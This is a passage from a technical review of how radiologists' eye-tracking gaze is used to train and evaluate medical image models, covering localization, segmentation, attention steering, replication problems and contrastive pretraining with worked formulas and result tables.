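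Saab and colleagues also tried four earlier methods that use gaze heatmaps. In 11 of 12 comparisons, these methods scored below a network trained on hand labels without gaze. On MRI, one scored 56.0, which is close to guessing. Most of the methods came from work on everyday photographs, where people find the object quickly. A radiologist searches for longer, and the heatmap includes all the places where she looked and found nothing.

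### Locations from gaze and dictation

A heatmap of a whole reading combines the gaze for every finding. *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen, 2023) used the timestamped dictation in REFLACX to separate the gaze for each finding.

Their software searches the transcript for words that name any of ten kinds of abnormality. For each mention, it collects the fixations from 1.5 seconds before the start of the sentence to the end of the last mention of the abnormality in that sentence, but none from before the start of the previous sentence. If a radiologist starts a sentence at 12 seconds and finishes the word "consolidation" at 14 seconds, the heatmap for consolidation uses her fixations between 10.5 and 14 seconds.

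The researchers chose this window by testing many combinations of start and end times and comparing the resulting gaze regions with ellipses that the radiologists had drawn. They measured the match by intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The best window scored 0.233, compared with 0.37 between two radiologists' ellipses for consolidation. The gaze regions are therefore poor outlines, but they may still point a network to roughly the right place.

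The network divides the X-ray into 1,024 cells and estimates the probability $p_j$ that cell j contains a given abnormality. It combines these into a probability for the whole image:

$$C=1-\prod_{j}(1-p_j)$$

If an image had only three cells, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, C would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.76. One cell with a high probability is enough to make the image positive. The network can therefore learn from both the 1,724 training X-rays with gaze and the 187,519 with only disease labels. If gaze gives a location, training raises the probabilities inside the gaze region and lowers them elsewhere. If only the label is available, training requires at least one high probability in a positive image and low probabilities throughout a negative one.

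The researchers trained one version of the same network without any locations and another with the hand-drawn ellipses. They then compared the regions each version highlighted on new X-rays against ellipses on those images.

| Abnormality | No locations | Gaze locations | Hand-drawn ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.201 | 0.256 | 0.335 |
| Consolidation | 0.242 | 0.324 | 0.380 |
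| Lung lesion | 0.113 | 0.213 | 0.203 |
| Enlarged heart outline | 0.386 | 0.379 | 0.747 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.180 |
| Fracture | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

On average, training with gaze closed about 40% of the gap between training with no locations and training with ellipses. All three versions detected disease about equally well, with AUROCs between 76.5 and 76.7. The network may already have learned most of what it could about diagnosis from nearly 190,000 labelled X-rays, leaving little to gain from 1,724 locations.

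Gaze helped only when it was matched to words. Using one heatmap of the whole reading for every finding lowered the score to 0.194, about the same as using no gaze.

Gaze did not improve the score for an enlarged heart outline, while ellipses nearly doubled it. A radiologist can probably judge the size of the heart without looking over all of it, so the gaze region covers only part of what the ellipse encloses. Pneumothorax and fracture were rare, with 48 and 34 training examples, and no method located fractures.

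The software that searches the transcripts caused some errors. It found nearly every mention of abnormalities in the lining of the lung, but only half of the mentions of lung nodules. To test the effect of such errors, the researchers removed about 45% of the lung-lining mentions and added some false ones. The score for that finding fell from 0.246 to 0.227, about halfway to the 0.210 of a network trained without locations. The researchers expected language models to make fewer of these mistakes. Better transcripts would not help when a radiologist names two findings in one sentence, because both then get the same heatmap. Nor would they help when she looks ahead to the next finding while still describing the previous one.

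The same network needed only 15% of the ellipses to match the score it reached with all the gaze data, so one X-ray with ellipses was as useful as about seven with gaze. If drawing the ellipses takes a minute, gaze is better only if recording it adds less than about nine seconds per X-ray. Radiologists dictate anyway, so recording gaze could add almost no time in a reading room with a tracker that needs little attention. It added more time in the REFLACX laboratory, which required repeated calibrations and fixed head positions.

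The method also failed to transfer to the 1,064 usable X-rays in EGD-CXR, where the network located abnormalities no better than one trained without locations. The researchers suggest that the time window may suit only some radiologists, that the slower tracker may matter, and that the collection may be too small. Any of these would be a problem for a hospital using the method on its own recordings.

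### Outlines

Surgeons and radiotherapists often need the exact extent of a tumour or organ, which a model gives by marking every pixel that belongs to it. This task is called segmentation. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which compares the model's region A with a reference region B:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

If each region has 1,000 pixels and they share 800, Dice is 0.80, or 80 on the scale used below. Intersection over union is 0.67, so the two scores aren't interchangeable.

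*Gaze2Segment* (2016), an early pilot, used a radiologist's gaze to choose a region of interest, then sampled pixels inside and outside the object to start a conventional segmentation program. In *Eye Tracking for Deep Learning Segmentation Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Stember, Celik and colleagues tested whether gaze could produce the outline itself. One radiologist moved his eyes around the borders of 356 meningiomas (tumours of the membranes around the brain) and 19 other structures, such as livers and kidneys. This took about 38 minutes, or six seconds per image.

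The eye-traced tumour outlines had a Dice of 85 against outlines that the same radiologist later drew by hand. Networks trained on each set scored almost the same on 50 new images, with 73 for eye tracing and 74 for hand drawing. But the 38 minutes don't include going through the video afterwards to note when each trace began and ended. Many of the tumours were also large, so an error of a few pixels mattered less.

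The eye traces cut across corners of the outline, most visibly around a liver traced at the end of the session, when the radiologist was probably tired. The software also joined each trace into a shape with no inward curves, so it would have filled in any dent in a tumour's edge. Stember and colleagues call the tracing "tedious, tiring" and very different from how radiologists normally look at images.

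#### A shared benchmark

In *Weakly-supervised Medical Image Segmentation with Gaze Annotations*, Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2024) replaced tracing with an easier task. The annotator finds the object, looks it over thoroughly and presses a key. The team collected gaze this way for 900 images of polyps from a camera inside the bowel and 789 MRI slices of the prostate. Most later work on gaze-trained segmentation uses these recordings.

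Collecting gaze for the 900 polyp images took 2.2 hours, or about nine seconds per image. Full outlines would take 18.7 hours, or 75 seconds per image. Other shortcuts are also much faster than full outlines, with scribbles taking 2.6 hours, boxes 3.1 and sets of labelled points 4.8. Gaze saves only about a second and a half per image over scribbles.

To turn the gaze heatmap into an outline, Zhong and colleagues adjust it to follow visible edges in the image and apply a cut-off. No single cut-off suits every image, so they train two networks, one on generous outlines that include some healthy tissue and one on strict outlines that miss parts of the polyp, and combine their predictions. Networks tend to learn the common pattern in noisy labels first and the individual errors later. The training therefore also penalizes disagreement between the two networks, which slows the learning of errors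 that appear in only one set of outlines.

Later methods improved on this:

| Training labels and method | Polyps (Dice) | Prostate (Dice) |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, best method | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| Scribbles, best method for each | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| Gaze, plain heatmap | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| Gaze, Zhong and colleagues | 77.8 | 77.6 |
| Gaze and generated text, 2025 | 80.8 | 80.5 |
| Gaze track (GradTrack), 2025 | 81.0 | 80.3 |
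| Gaze track (TrailNet), 2026 | 81.9 | 81.3 |
| Full outlines, U-Net | 82.1 | 80.6 |
| Full outlines, TrailNet's network | 86.7 | 82.8 |

*From Gaze to Insight* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) supplements gaze with text from a vision-language model, which describes the position, shape and edges of the polyp or prostate. A first network learns from this text and the most reliable gaze regions, then guides a second network that learns from all the gaze data. The text contributes little, since replacing the full prompt with a blank one lowered the polyp score only from 80.8 to 79.8. Hiding image patches where the two networks strongly disagreed mattered more, as the score without this step was 76.2.

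*Enjoying Information Dividend* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced GradTrack, which uses the order of the fixations. It starts with those from the end of the recording, when the annotator has already found the object, and gradually adds the earlier, less reliable ones. GradTrack is built on a network called nnU-Net. In the paper's tests, nnU-Net trained on full outlines scored 88.4 on polyps and 82.4 on the prostate, which is 7.4 and 2.2 points higher than GradTrack. The paper reports a gap of only 1.1 points on polyps, but that is against full outlines used with U-Net, an older and weaker network.

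Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *From Spatial Semantics to Temporal Context*, because they trained the same network with gaze and with full outlines. The network trained with full outlines scored 4.8 points higher on polyps and 1.5 points higher on the prostate. In their gaze method, TrailNet, one version of the network receives the image during training, together with the position, duration and speed of the gaze at each fixation. A second version learns to imitate the first from the image alone, so the finished model doesn't need gaze data.

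The order of fixations matters less than the titles of these papers imply. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that shuffling the order lowered the scores by 0.9 and 1.1 points, and reversing it lowered them by about half a point. The spread between repeated training runs was 0.3 to 0.5 points. Most of the useful information is in where the annotator looked, which an ordinary heatmap shows.

The benchmark doesn't test whether gaze is a by-product of diagnosis that takes no extra effort to collect, as papers in this line of work often describe it. Its annotators had experience in medical imaging and training in eye tracking, and their instructions were to cover the whole object with their eyes. They were labelling images, much as someone with a mouse would. In ordinary reading, a doctor may recognise a polyp from one look at its centre, and the heatmap would show a spot instead of the polyp's shape.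 If the doctor missed a polyp, it would be labelled as healthy tissue. The results also include less real gaze than they may seem to, because Chen and colleagues' third test, on skin lesions, used simulated gaze.

#### Gaze as a pointer

Other researchers use gaze to support outlines instead of replacing them. *Human Gaze-based Dual Teacher Guidance Learning for Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses gaze heatmaps to help a network learn which regions to focus on when some images have full outlines. In *Gaze-Assisted Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), Khaertdinova, Pershin and colleagues use gaze while the model is running to correct its outlines of 16 abdominal organs on CT. Their model reached an average Dice of 90.5, compared with 85.8 for nnU-Net, which runs without human help.

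The most recent work, *GEG-SAM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also needs gaze for every new image. It starts from SAM3, a general segmentation model that outlines whatever a user points at. It leaves SAM3 unchanged and trains small added parts that feed it information from the gaze. No one draws outlines for training, because SAM3 produces them from the longer fixations. The average Dice on five collections of polyp images was 86.4, compared with 87.4 for Polyp-PVT, a specialised model that learned from full outlines and needs no gaze.

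In their tests, the earlier gaze-trained networks also coped badly with images from new sources. Zhong and colleagues' method averaged 60.7 across the five collections and scored 41.6 on the hardest one, while Chen and colleagues' averaged 34.1. GEG-SAM averaged 85.3 on the three collections not used in training, although it had the advantage of an expert looking at each test image.

Gaze compares less favorably with other kinds of prompts when the model is as capable as SAM3. With no added training, SAM3 scored 81.8 when gaze pointed to the polyp, 83.2 with ordinary point prompts and 91.5 with a box. The boxes came from the correct outlines, so hand-drawn boxes would score somewhat lower. But by Zhong and colleagues' timings, drawing a box takes only about three and a half seconds longer than looking the polyp over.

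## Steering a classifier's attention with gaze

A network that already has a disease label for every training image can use gaze as a hint about where in the image the evidence lies. Some researchers add a penalty when the network's attention map departs from the expert's gaze. Others delete the parts the expert hardly looked at, or feed gaze into a network that links image patches to one another. They hope the network will then need fewer training images and learn fewer shortcuts. Most of their papers report higher accuracy, but few include the comparisons needed to tell whether gaze was responsible.

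### Adding a penalty

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Follow My Eye*, trained networks to grade knee arthritis on X-rays, from 0 for a normal joint to 4 for the most severe disease. Two radiologists read training images while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Much of any recording shows the reader searching, so the researchers discarded stretches in which the gaze moved as it did on healthy knees, where there was nothing to find. This raised the average intersection over union between the gaze maps and boxes marking the abnormalities from 0.32 to 0.40.

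The last stage of their network turns the X-ray into a stack of 16-by-16 grids, each of which responds to a different visual pattern. The attention map for grade c is a weighted sum of these grids:

$$A^c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k(x,y)$ is the response of grid k at cell $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that grid in the score for grade c. The network's score for the grade is the average of this map over all cells, so cells with high values raise the score.

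During training, the usual classification penalty gains a second term:

$$L_{ac}=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{1}{XY}\sum_{x,y}\big(A(x,y)-G(x,y)\big)^2+\log\sigma$$

G is the gaze heatmap, A is the attention map for the predicted grade, and XY is the number of cells in each map. The training program learns σ, which sets how heavily a mismatch between the maps counts. The penalty is lowest when σ² equals m, the mean squared difference between the maps. At that point, a difference of 0.04 is multiplied by 12.5, but a difference of 0.16 is multiplied by only 3.1. Training therefore relies less on gaze that the network cannot match. But a single σ covers all the images, so the method can't give one gaze recording more weight than another.

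Once trained, the network needs only the X-ray as input. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues used gaze for 100 training images and varied the total number of labelled images from 200 to 1,000. Across three networks and five training-set sizes, training with gaze raised accuracy on 1,000 test images in all 15 comparisons, by 0.9 to 7.1 percentage points, with an average of 3.2.

The same radiologists also drew boxes around the abnormalities, and the researchers used these boxes in place of the gaze maps. This comparison separates the benefit of knowing the location from any benefit specific to gaze. With 400 training images, accuracy was 54.4% with 100 boxes and 54.2% with 100 gaze maps. Boxes did slightly better with 600 and 800 images, and gaze did better with 1,000. So gaze seems to have worked about as well as boxes, and it took 31 to 60% less time to collect, depending on the grade.

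Some of the results are hard to reconcile, though. Doubling the number of gaze maps to 200 lowered accuracy with both 400 and 1,000 images. The paper also gives two accuracies for the same 50-layer network trained on 1,000 images and 100 gaze maps, 64.9% in one table and 61.7% in another. Without gaze, that network scored 61.6%, so the gain was either 3.3 or 0.1 percentage points.

RadioTransformer, by Bhattacharya, Jain and Prasanna, gets more use out of a small number of gaze recordings. *Shedding light on ai in radiology* (Neves, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how a teacher network learns to predict experts' gaze heatmaps. A student network then learns to classify images and predict its own heatmaps, with a penalty when they differ from the teacher's. Because the teacher can produce a heatmap for any image, most training images don't need a gaze recording. Both networks have one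 part for overall context and another for fine detail, modelled on the global-focal account of how radiologists search. The developers reported better classification on every dataset they tried. However, a teacher network can help a student learn for reasons unrelated to gaze, so the fairest comparison would be with a teacher trained without gaze data.

### Removing what the expert did not look at

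A penalty only discourages a network from using the wrong region. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, instead withhold the region from most of the network. Their model, EG-ViT, is a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and uses attention weights to pass information between them. It works as follows:

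1. The model cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches, in a 14-by-14 grid, and converts each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding.
2. The researchers shrink the gaze heatmap to the same grid. The 49 patches with the highest gaze values keep their embeddings, and the other 147 are set to zero.
3. The embeddings pass through every layer except the last.
4. Just before the last layer, the model adds back the original embeddings of all 196 patches.

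The last step is a residual connection, which lets information skip some of the layers. If $z_i$ is the original embedding of patch i and $\tilde z_i$ is its value after the earlier layers, the last layer receives $\tilde z_i+z_i$ for a patch that the expert viewed and only $z_i$ for one that she didn't. Ma and colleagues added this step because unviewed patches can hold useful background and the layout of the whole image matters. But a hospital marker in the corner also still reaches the last layer, so the model could still learn to use it as a shortcut, although the design makes this harder.

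They tested EG-ViT on mammograms, which it classified as normal, benign or malignant, and on the pneumothorax X-rays for which Saab and colleagues had recorded gaze. They also tried three other ways of choosing which 49 patches to keep.

| Model and patches kept | Mammograms, accuracy | Pneumothorax, accuracy | Pneumothorax, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, all patches | 83.1 | 81.2 | 74.5 |
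| 49 patches with the highest model attention | 83.1 | 82.4 | 64.2 |
| 7-by-7 block around the peak of the model's attention | 83.1 | 82.0 | 57.7 |
| 7-by-7 block around the most-viewed patch | 79.5 | 84.0 | 65.9 |
| 49 most-viewed patches (EG-ViT) | 92.8 | 85.6 | 74.1 |
| ResNet-50, no gaze | 91.6 | 69.2 | 69.3 |
| Larger transformer, no gaze | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.7 |

The middle rows are the best evidence for the method. All four masks keep the same number of patches, yet the scattered gaze mask did best, so it matters which patches remain.

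The comparison with other networks is less impressive. The mammogram percentages come from a test set of 83 image crops. EG-ViT classified 77 correctly, an ordinary ResNet-50 76 and the small transformer 69. Gaze brought a transformer that performed poorly on a small dataset up to the level of a convolutional network without gaze. Each test crop that contained a mass was centred on it, while the normal crops came from random places, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would do on a whole mammogram. On pneumothorax, accuracy rose by 4.4 points but AUROC did not rise, so the model became no better at ranking diseased cases above healthy ones.

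### Linking patches in a graph

A graph network treats each patch of an image as a node and connects it to the patches most similar to it, wherever they are. Each layer then updates a patch's description using its differences from its neighbours. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *GazeGNN*, added gaze to the description of each patch:

$$x_i=x_i^{(I)}+x_i^{(T)}+e_i$$

The first term describes the pixels of patch i, and the last encodes its position. The middle term is the total time the radiologist spent looking at the patch, copied into every entry of the list. If she looked at a patch for 0.3 seconds and returned to it for 0.5 seconds, the model adds 0.8 to every entry. The model doesn't need to compute a heatmap, so it classifies an image in about 0.35 seconds, compared with more than nine seconds for a design that takes heatmaps as input.

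GazeGNN needs a radiologist's gaze for every new X-ray. On the three-way EGD-CXR task, it scored 83.2% with gaze and 80.4% without it. The test set had 107 X-rays, so gaze raised the number of correct answers from 86 to 89.

When a model receives gaze at test time, a gain in accuracy may also come from the radiologist's reaction to the image. In *FixationFormer*, Beckmann and Risse (2026) trained a network on gaze recordings without the images, and it classified 60% of the EGD-CXR test cases correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. A model that uses this information relies partly on the expert's reaction, and in practice the expert would be about to give her own diagnosis anyway.

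Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze-directed Vision GNN for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Medical Image*, avoid this problem by predicting the gaze. The first part of their model, GD-ViG, learns to produce a gaze map from the X-ray, with the mean squared difference from the real map as its penalty. The second part uses the predicted map to decide which patches to connect. The distance from patch i to patch j is

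$$\text{dist}(i,j)=\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+\lambda\,(g_i-g_j)^2\,g_i$$

where $x_i$ describes the patch, $g_i$ is its predicted gaze and λ is 3. Suppose patch i has a gaze value of 0.9. A neighbour with a value of 0.8 adds only 0.03 to the distance, while one with a value of 0.1 adds 1.73. Patches that an expert would probably look at therefore tend to connect to each other. If patch i has a value of 0.1 itself, even a neighbour at 0.9 adds just 0.19, so similarity in appearance mostly determines the links between unviewed patches.

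GD-ViG scored 85.0% on EGD-CXR, compared with 75.7% for a similar graph network without gaze. On pneumothorax, the scores were 87.2% and 83.2%. But a predicted gaze map contains no information that isn't already in the X-ray, so any benefit must come from what the model learned in training or from the extra network that draws the map. On EGD-CXR, the score was 80.4% with a convolutional version of that network, 83.2% with a graph version and 85.0% with a combination, so about half the total gain depended on the network's design. The researchers didn't train the same network on something other than gaze, such as boxes, which would have shown how much of the remaining gain came from radiologists' gaze.

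Sultana, Qin and Yin (2024), in *Seeing Through Expert's Eyes*, also built a graph network that needs only the image once it is trained. It learns from transcribed reports as well as gaze, so the contribution of gaze is harder to isolate.

### What the experiments show about shortcuts

Ma et al. and Wu et al. both present their models as remedies for shortcuts. Ma et al. cite a real case of the corner-marker problem, in which a pneumonia network learned to detect a metal token on the scans and did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

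The evidence that gaze supervision corrects shortcuts is mostly attention maps. Ma and colleagues inspected the maps for all 410 mammograms and judged EG-ViT's to be significantly better than the plain transformer's in 264. Of those, they considered 151 to show a corrected shortcut, such as attention to the edge of the background, and 113 to show stronger attention to the right region. Wu and colleagues show maps in which GD-ViG highlights the pneumothorax while other networks, including two that use gaze, highlight irrelevant areas. But a network trained towards gaze will tend to produce maps that look more like gaze, and these may not show what the network relies on. Neither team put a marker in the training images and removed it for the test, or tried the model at a hospital that didn't use the marker.

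Wang, Pan and colleagues added random noise to the test data. GazeGNN lost 2.8 points of accuracy, while a network trained with an attention penalty lost 13.8. They conclude that a model is more robust if it also receives gaze at test time. However, the gaze came from a radiologist who had read the clean X-rays, so GazeGNN had an undamaged source of information about each image that the other network lacked. At a new hospital with poorer images, the radiologist's gaze would change too.

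### The dispute over accuracy

Neves and colleagues reviewed 60 studies and found conflicting results on whether gaze helps. The clearest conflict concerns a network that predicts both a diagnosis and a gaze map from the same early layers. Karargyris and colleagues tried this design on EGD-CXR, and Agnihotri, Ketabi and Khalvati later repeated it. According to Neves and colleagues, adding gaze made classification worse in both studies, even though the predicted maps moved closer to the radiologist's gaze. Agnihotri and colleagues concluded that gaze data wasn't worth the effort of collecting.

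Watanabe and colleagues then added a penalty that tied the attention map of the shared layers directly to the gaze, and classification improved. Neves and colleagues suggest that in the earlier version, the layers that draw the gaze map could learn their task without changing the shared layers, so the diagnosis gained nothing. This is plausible, and it favours the direct penalty used in *Follow My Eye*. But Neves and colleagues also describe a second design, which Karargyris and colleagues and Agnihotri and colleagues tested in equivalent experiments with different results. They attribute the difference to how each group evaluated the model. If evaluation alone can change the results, it might also explain part of Watanabe and colleagues' improvement.

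In *EyeXNet*, Hsieh, Luís and colleagues (2024) attribute the disagreement to researchers using raw gaze without considering what the radiologist was doing. They kept only gaze from the moments when radiologists were reporting a finding, and combined it with the X-ray in eight different networks that locate abnormalities. They scored each network by the share of abnormalities it found, averaged over four limits on the number of false alarms. Gaze raised this score in seven of the eight networks, in one case from 0.688 to 0.782. In the eighth, DenseNet161, it lowered the score from 0.820 to 0.775. DenseNet161 without gaze had the highest score overall, slightly ahead of the best network with gaze, which scored 0.817.

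#### When other teams rerun a method

Researchers who propose a new method usually rerun older ones for comparison, and these reruns serve as rough replications. Ma and colleagues applied the attention penalty from *Follow My Eye* to three ResNets on two datasets. Accuracy rose in three of the six comparisons and fell in the rest. Wu and colleagues found gains of about five points for all three ResNets on EGD-CXR. On pneumothorax, accuracy barely changed, but AUROC fell by 11 to 16 points. These teams had little reason to tune a rival method carefully, so the results may understate its performance.

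The baselines vary even more than the methods. An 18-layer ResNet without gaze scored 71.7% on pneumothorax in Ma and colleagues' experiments and 83.2% in Wu and colleagues'. The two teams may have divided the images differently, but a model that always predicted "no pneumothorax" would have scored about 77% on this collection, higher than Ma and colleagues' baseline. A method that beats that baseline by ten points might be no better than Wu and colleagues' ResNet without gaze.

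GazeGNN's result depends on how its developers chose the final model. Training produces many versions of a network, and researchers normally use a separate validation set to decide which one to test. Wang, Pan and colleagues instead saved the version with the best accuracy on the test images, which favours versions that happened to do well on those 107 X-rays. Beckmann and Risse reran GazeGNN that way and got 82.9% accuracy, close to the published figure. When they chose the version on a validation set, the average over five runs was 71.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Setting aside training images for validation may explain some of the 12-point drop, but the drop is much larger than the 2.8 points that gaze had added.

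Beckmann and Risse then tested their own model, FixationFormer, with the stricter procedure. FixationFormer represents each fixation by its position, start time and duration, and uses attention weights to pass information from the fixations to the image patches. Like GazeGNN, it needs gaze data at test time. They trained each version five times.

| Input | EGD-CXR | Pneumothorax | REFLACX |
|---|---|---|---|
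| Gaze only | 60.0 | 79.2 | 50.6 |
| Image only | 81.5 ± 1.5 | 86.3 ± 1.1 | 64.9 ± 1.2 |
| Image and gaze | 84.1 ± 1.1 | 85.0 ± 1.6 | 70.1 ± 0.9 |

Gaze improved the score slightly on EGD-CXR, not at all on pneumothorax and by five points on REFLACX. (A second version, which also updates the description of the gaze, scored 82.8, 86.4 and 68.1.) These differences may reflect where the labels came from. In REFLACX, the radiologist whose gaze was recorded also chose the labels, so the gaze can reveal the label the model has to predict. In EGD-CXR, the labels came from the hospital's diagnosis. Three datasets are too few to settle this, but the REFLACX gain is only weak evidence that gaze helps a model find disease.

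The image network in these tests had already trained on a large collection of chest X-rays and reports. When Beckmann and Risse replaced it with one trained on everyday photographs, the image-only score on EGD-CXR was 64.5%, and adding gaze raised it to 72.9%. Gaze may be most useful when little other medical data is available. However, pretraining on X-rays and reports added 17 points without any gaze, and hospitals already have those reports but not gaze recordings.

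### The largest test

*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study so far. Five radiologists and three residents each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. The researchers used each gaze recording to darken the parts of the X-ray that the reader hadn't looked at, which gave them 5,685 masked images. They trained seven types of network to grade lung disease from 0 to 3, with ten random starting points each. They first trained the networks on masked images, then retrained the final layers on the 80 originals. In total, they tested 910 models on X-rays from 1,366 other patients.

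They measured performance with the macro F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, balances missed cases against false alarms and counts each grade equally. Gaze from one reader raised the score by 1.9 points on average, but this gain was not statistically significant. Gaze from three residents raised it by 5.9 points, gaze from five radiologists by 5.4, and gaze from all eight readers by 7.5.

One reader's mask kept only about 21% of the image, so it could easily remove evidence of disease. All eight readers' masks combined covered about 45%. With masks from all eight readers, the five convolutional networks gained 7.8 to 14.8 points. One transformer was unchanged, and the other got worse on every measure, although EG-ViT is a transformer of the same kind. Kittisut and colleagues suggest that 80 source images are too few for transformers.

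These gains don't show that gaze was responsible. In the comparison without gaze, Kittisut and colleagues trained only the final layers and left the rest of the network as it was after training on everyday photographs. In every network with gaze, they trained all the layers on chest X-rays. They acknowledge that this design can't separate the benefit of gaze from that of the extra training. They didn't train the whole network without gaze because updating it on 80 images risks overfitting, but they could have included that version as a further comparison.

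The difference between one reader and several is more informative, because all those networks had the same kind of training. But more readers also meant more masked images, 5,685 for all eight compared with about 711 for one. Kittisut and colleagues point out that the five radiologists supplied 68% more images than the three residents but produced a slightly smaller gain, so volume can't be the whole explanation. Volume could still explain most of the difference if the benefit of extra images levels off somewhere between 711 and 2,120.

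The team also tested the models, without retraining, on two outside collections, using the simpler task of separating normal from abnormal X-rays. On one, gaze from every group of readers improved AUROC, by 1.9 to 4.2 points, while gaze from single readers made no difference on average. On the other, no group's gaze produced a significant difference from the baseline, and gaze from single readers lowered AUROC by 1.4 points on average. The radiologist whose gaze had helped most on the original hospital's X-rays ranked last of the eight on both outside collections. A hospital that chose a reader by testing on its own images could therefore pick one whose gaze works poorly on images from elsewhere.

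### Simpler maps

Radiologists concentrate their gaze on the middle of a chest X-ray. Lee and colleagues divided 41 X-rays into 4-by-4 grids and found that five radiologists spent the most time on the four central squares, which contain much of the lungs and heart. In REFLACX, an average gaze heatmap fitted to each patient's anatomy matched the marked abnormalities nearly as well as the real gaze did. A fixed heatmap over the chest might therefore give a network much of the same guidance without an eye tracker. The same may be true of knee X-rays, where the signs of arthritis lie around the joint.

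Three comparisons would help identify what gaze contributes. If a centred blob works as well as gaze, the network only needed to learn to ignore the edges. If gaze maps work just as well when swapped between images, the benefit comes from the general viewing pattern or simply from hiding parts of the image, which can reduce overfitting by itself. Comparing gaze with boxes drawn around lesions would show whether gaze is worth collecting when someone could mark the location directly.

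| Study | Other maps compared | Training runs per setting | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Follow My Eye* | Lesion boxes | Not stated | No |
| Ma and colleagues, EG-ViT | Model's own attention, block around the gaze peak | Not stated | No |
| *GazeGNN* | None | Not stated | No, only added noise |
| Wu and colleagues, GD-ViG | None | Not stated | No |
| Beckmann and Risse, FixationFormer | None | 5 | No |
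| Kittisut and colleagues, GazeRIB | Gaze from different readers | 10 | Two collections |

None of these papers reports comparing real gaze with a centred blob or with gaze shuffled between images. Ma and colleagues come closest with the 7-by-7 block around the most-viewed patch, but its position still came from gaze. Neither test would need new recordings. Kittisut and colleagues, for example, could apply their 5,685 existing masks to the wrong X-rays and retrain the same networks. The number of readers, the number of images and the amount of darkening would stay the same.

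## Gaze in pretraining and in models that write reports

Hospitals hold far more X-rays with written reports than X-rays with gaze recordings. Many recent medical models are therefore pretrained on images and reports before they learn any particular task. Gaze data can help at this stage because an eye tracker can record where a radiologist looks as she dictates each sentence of her report. Researchers first used these recordings to link sentences to places in the image. More recently, they have tried to teach models the order in which radiologists look at those places.

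### Linking sentences to places

The usual starting point is contrastive pretraining, the method behind a well-known model called CLIP. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each report. The training program takes a batch of image-report pairs and adjusts both networks so that an image's list resembles the list for its own report more than the lists for the other reports. For image k in a batch of b pairs, the penalty is

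$$L_k=-\ln\frac{e^{s_{kk}/\tau}}{\sum_{l=1}^{b}e^{s_{kl}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{kl}$ is the similarity between image k and report l, and τ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose τ is 0.1 and an X-ray has a similarity of 0.6 to its own report and 0.5 and 0.3 to two others. The penalty is 0.35. If training raises the first similarity to 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.05.

A model trained this way can classify X-rays without further training (zero-shot classification). Researchers write a description of each disease, and the model picks the description most similar to the image.

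The formula compares whole images with whole reports. If a report mentions an enlarged heart and fluid at the base of the left lung, the model has to learn from many other examples which sentence goes with which region. *Eye-gaze Guided Multi-modal Alignment for Medical Representation Learning* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses gaze to link them. Its method, EGMA, trains on the roughly 3,700 X-rays in EGD-CXR and REFLACX. For each dictated sentence, EGMA makes a heatmap of where the radiologist looked while saying it and divides the heatmap into a grid of patches. Patches with any gaze count as matches for that sentence, and the rest count as mismatches. An added penalty pushes the model's sentence-to-patch similarities towards this pattern. A second penalty uses the same links to rebuild each patch's description from its matching sentences, and each sentence's description from its matching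 patches.

EGMA starts from the trained weights of MedCLIP, an earlier medical model. Ma and colleagues compared EGMA with the original MedCLIP, so the difference in scores includes the effects of both gaze and extra training on these X-rays. They also varied how many of the X-rays had gaze data, which helps to separate the two effects. The scores are zero-shot accuracies.

| X-rays with gaze | Five diseases (CheXpert) | Pneumothorax |
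|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, no extra training | 57.5 | 58.4 |
| 37 | 58.9 | 57.9 |
| 185 | 58.9 | 59.2 |
| 370 | 59.3 | 58.3 |
| 1,848 | 59.6 | 61.4 |
| All | 61.3 | 63.6 |

On CheXpert, more than a third of the total gain appeared with just 37 gaze recordings, and most of that probably came from the extra training. The rest came as more recordings were added. This is decent evidence that the links help, though a run with no gaze, or with gaze from the wrong X-rays, would have been a better test.

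The paper's largest gain is misleading. On a third collection, of pneumonia X-rays, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 77.0%, but the F1 score was only 43.5. If F1 is averaged over the two classes, as other scores in the same table imply, 43.5 is the lowest value possible at that accuracy. A model gets that score only by missing every case in one class, presumably the pneumonia cases.

#### A control with random heatmaps

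Kumar and Marttinen (2024), in *Improving Medical Multi-modal Contrastive Learning with Expert Annotations*, had about 1,000 gaze heatmaps from EGD-CXR and about 200,000 X-rays with reports. Their method, eCLIP, needs gaze only during training. It uses each heatmap to make a copy of the X-ray that emphasises what the radiologist looked at. It then blends the copy with the original in random proportions and pairs the result with the same report, which gives the model an additional correct match to learn from. Because gaze data is so scarce, eCLIP introduces these examples gradually. It uses none for the first tenth of training, then raises the chance of using one from 5% to 50%, and later cuts it to 10%.

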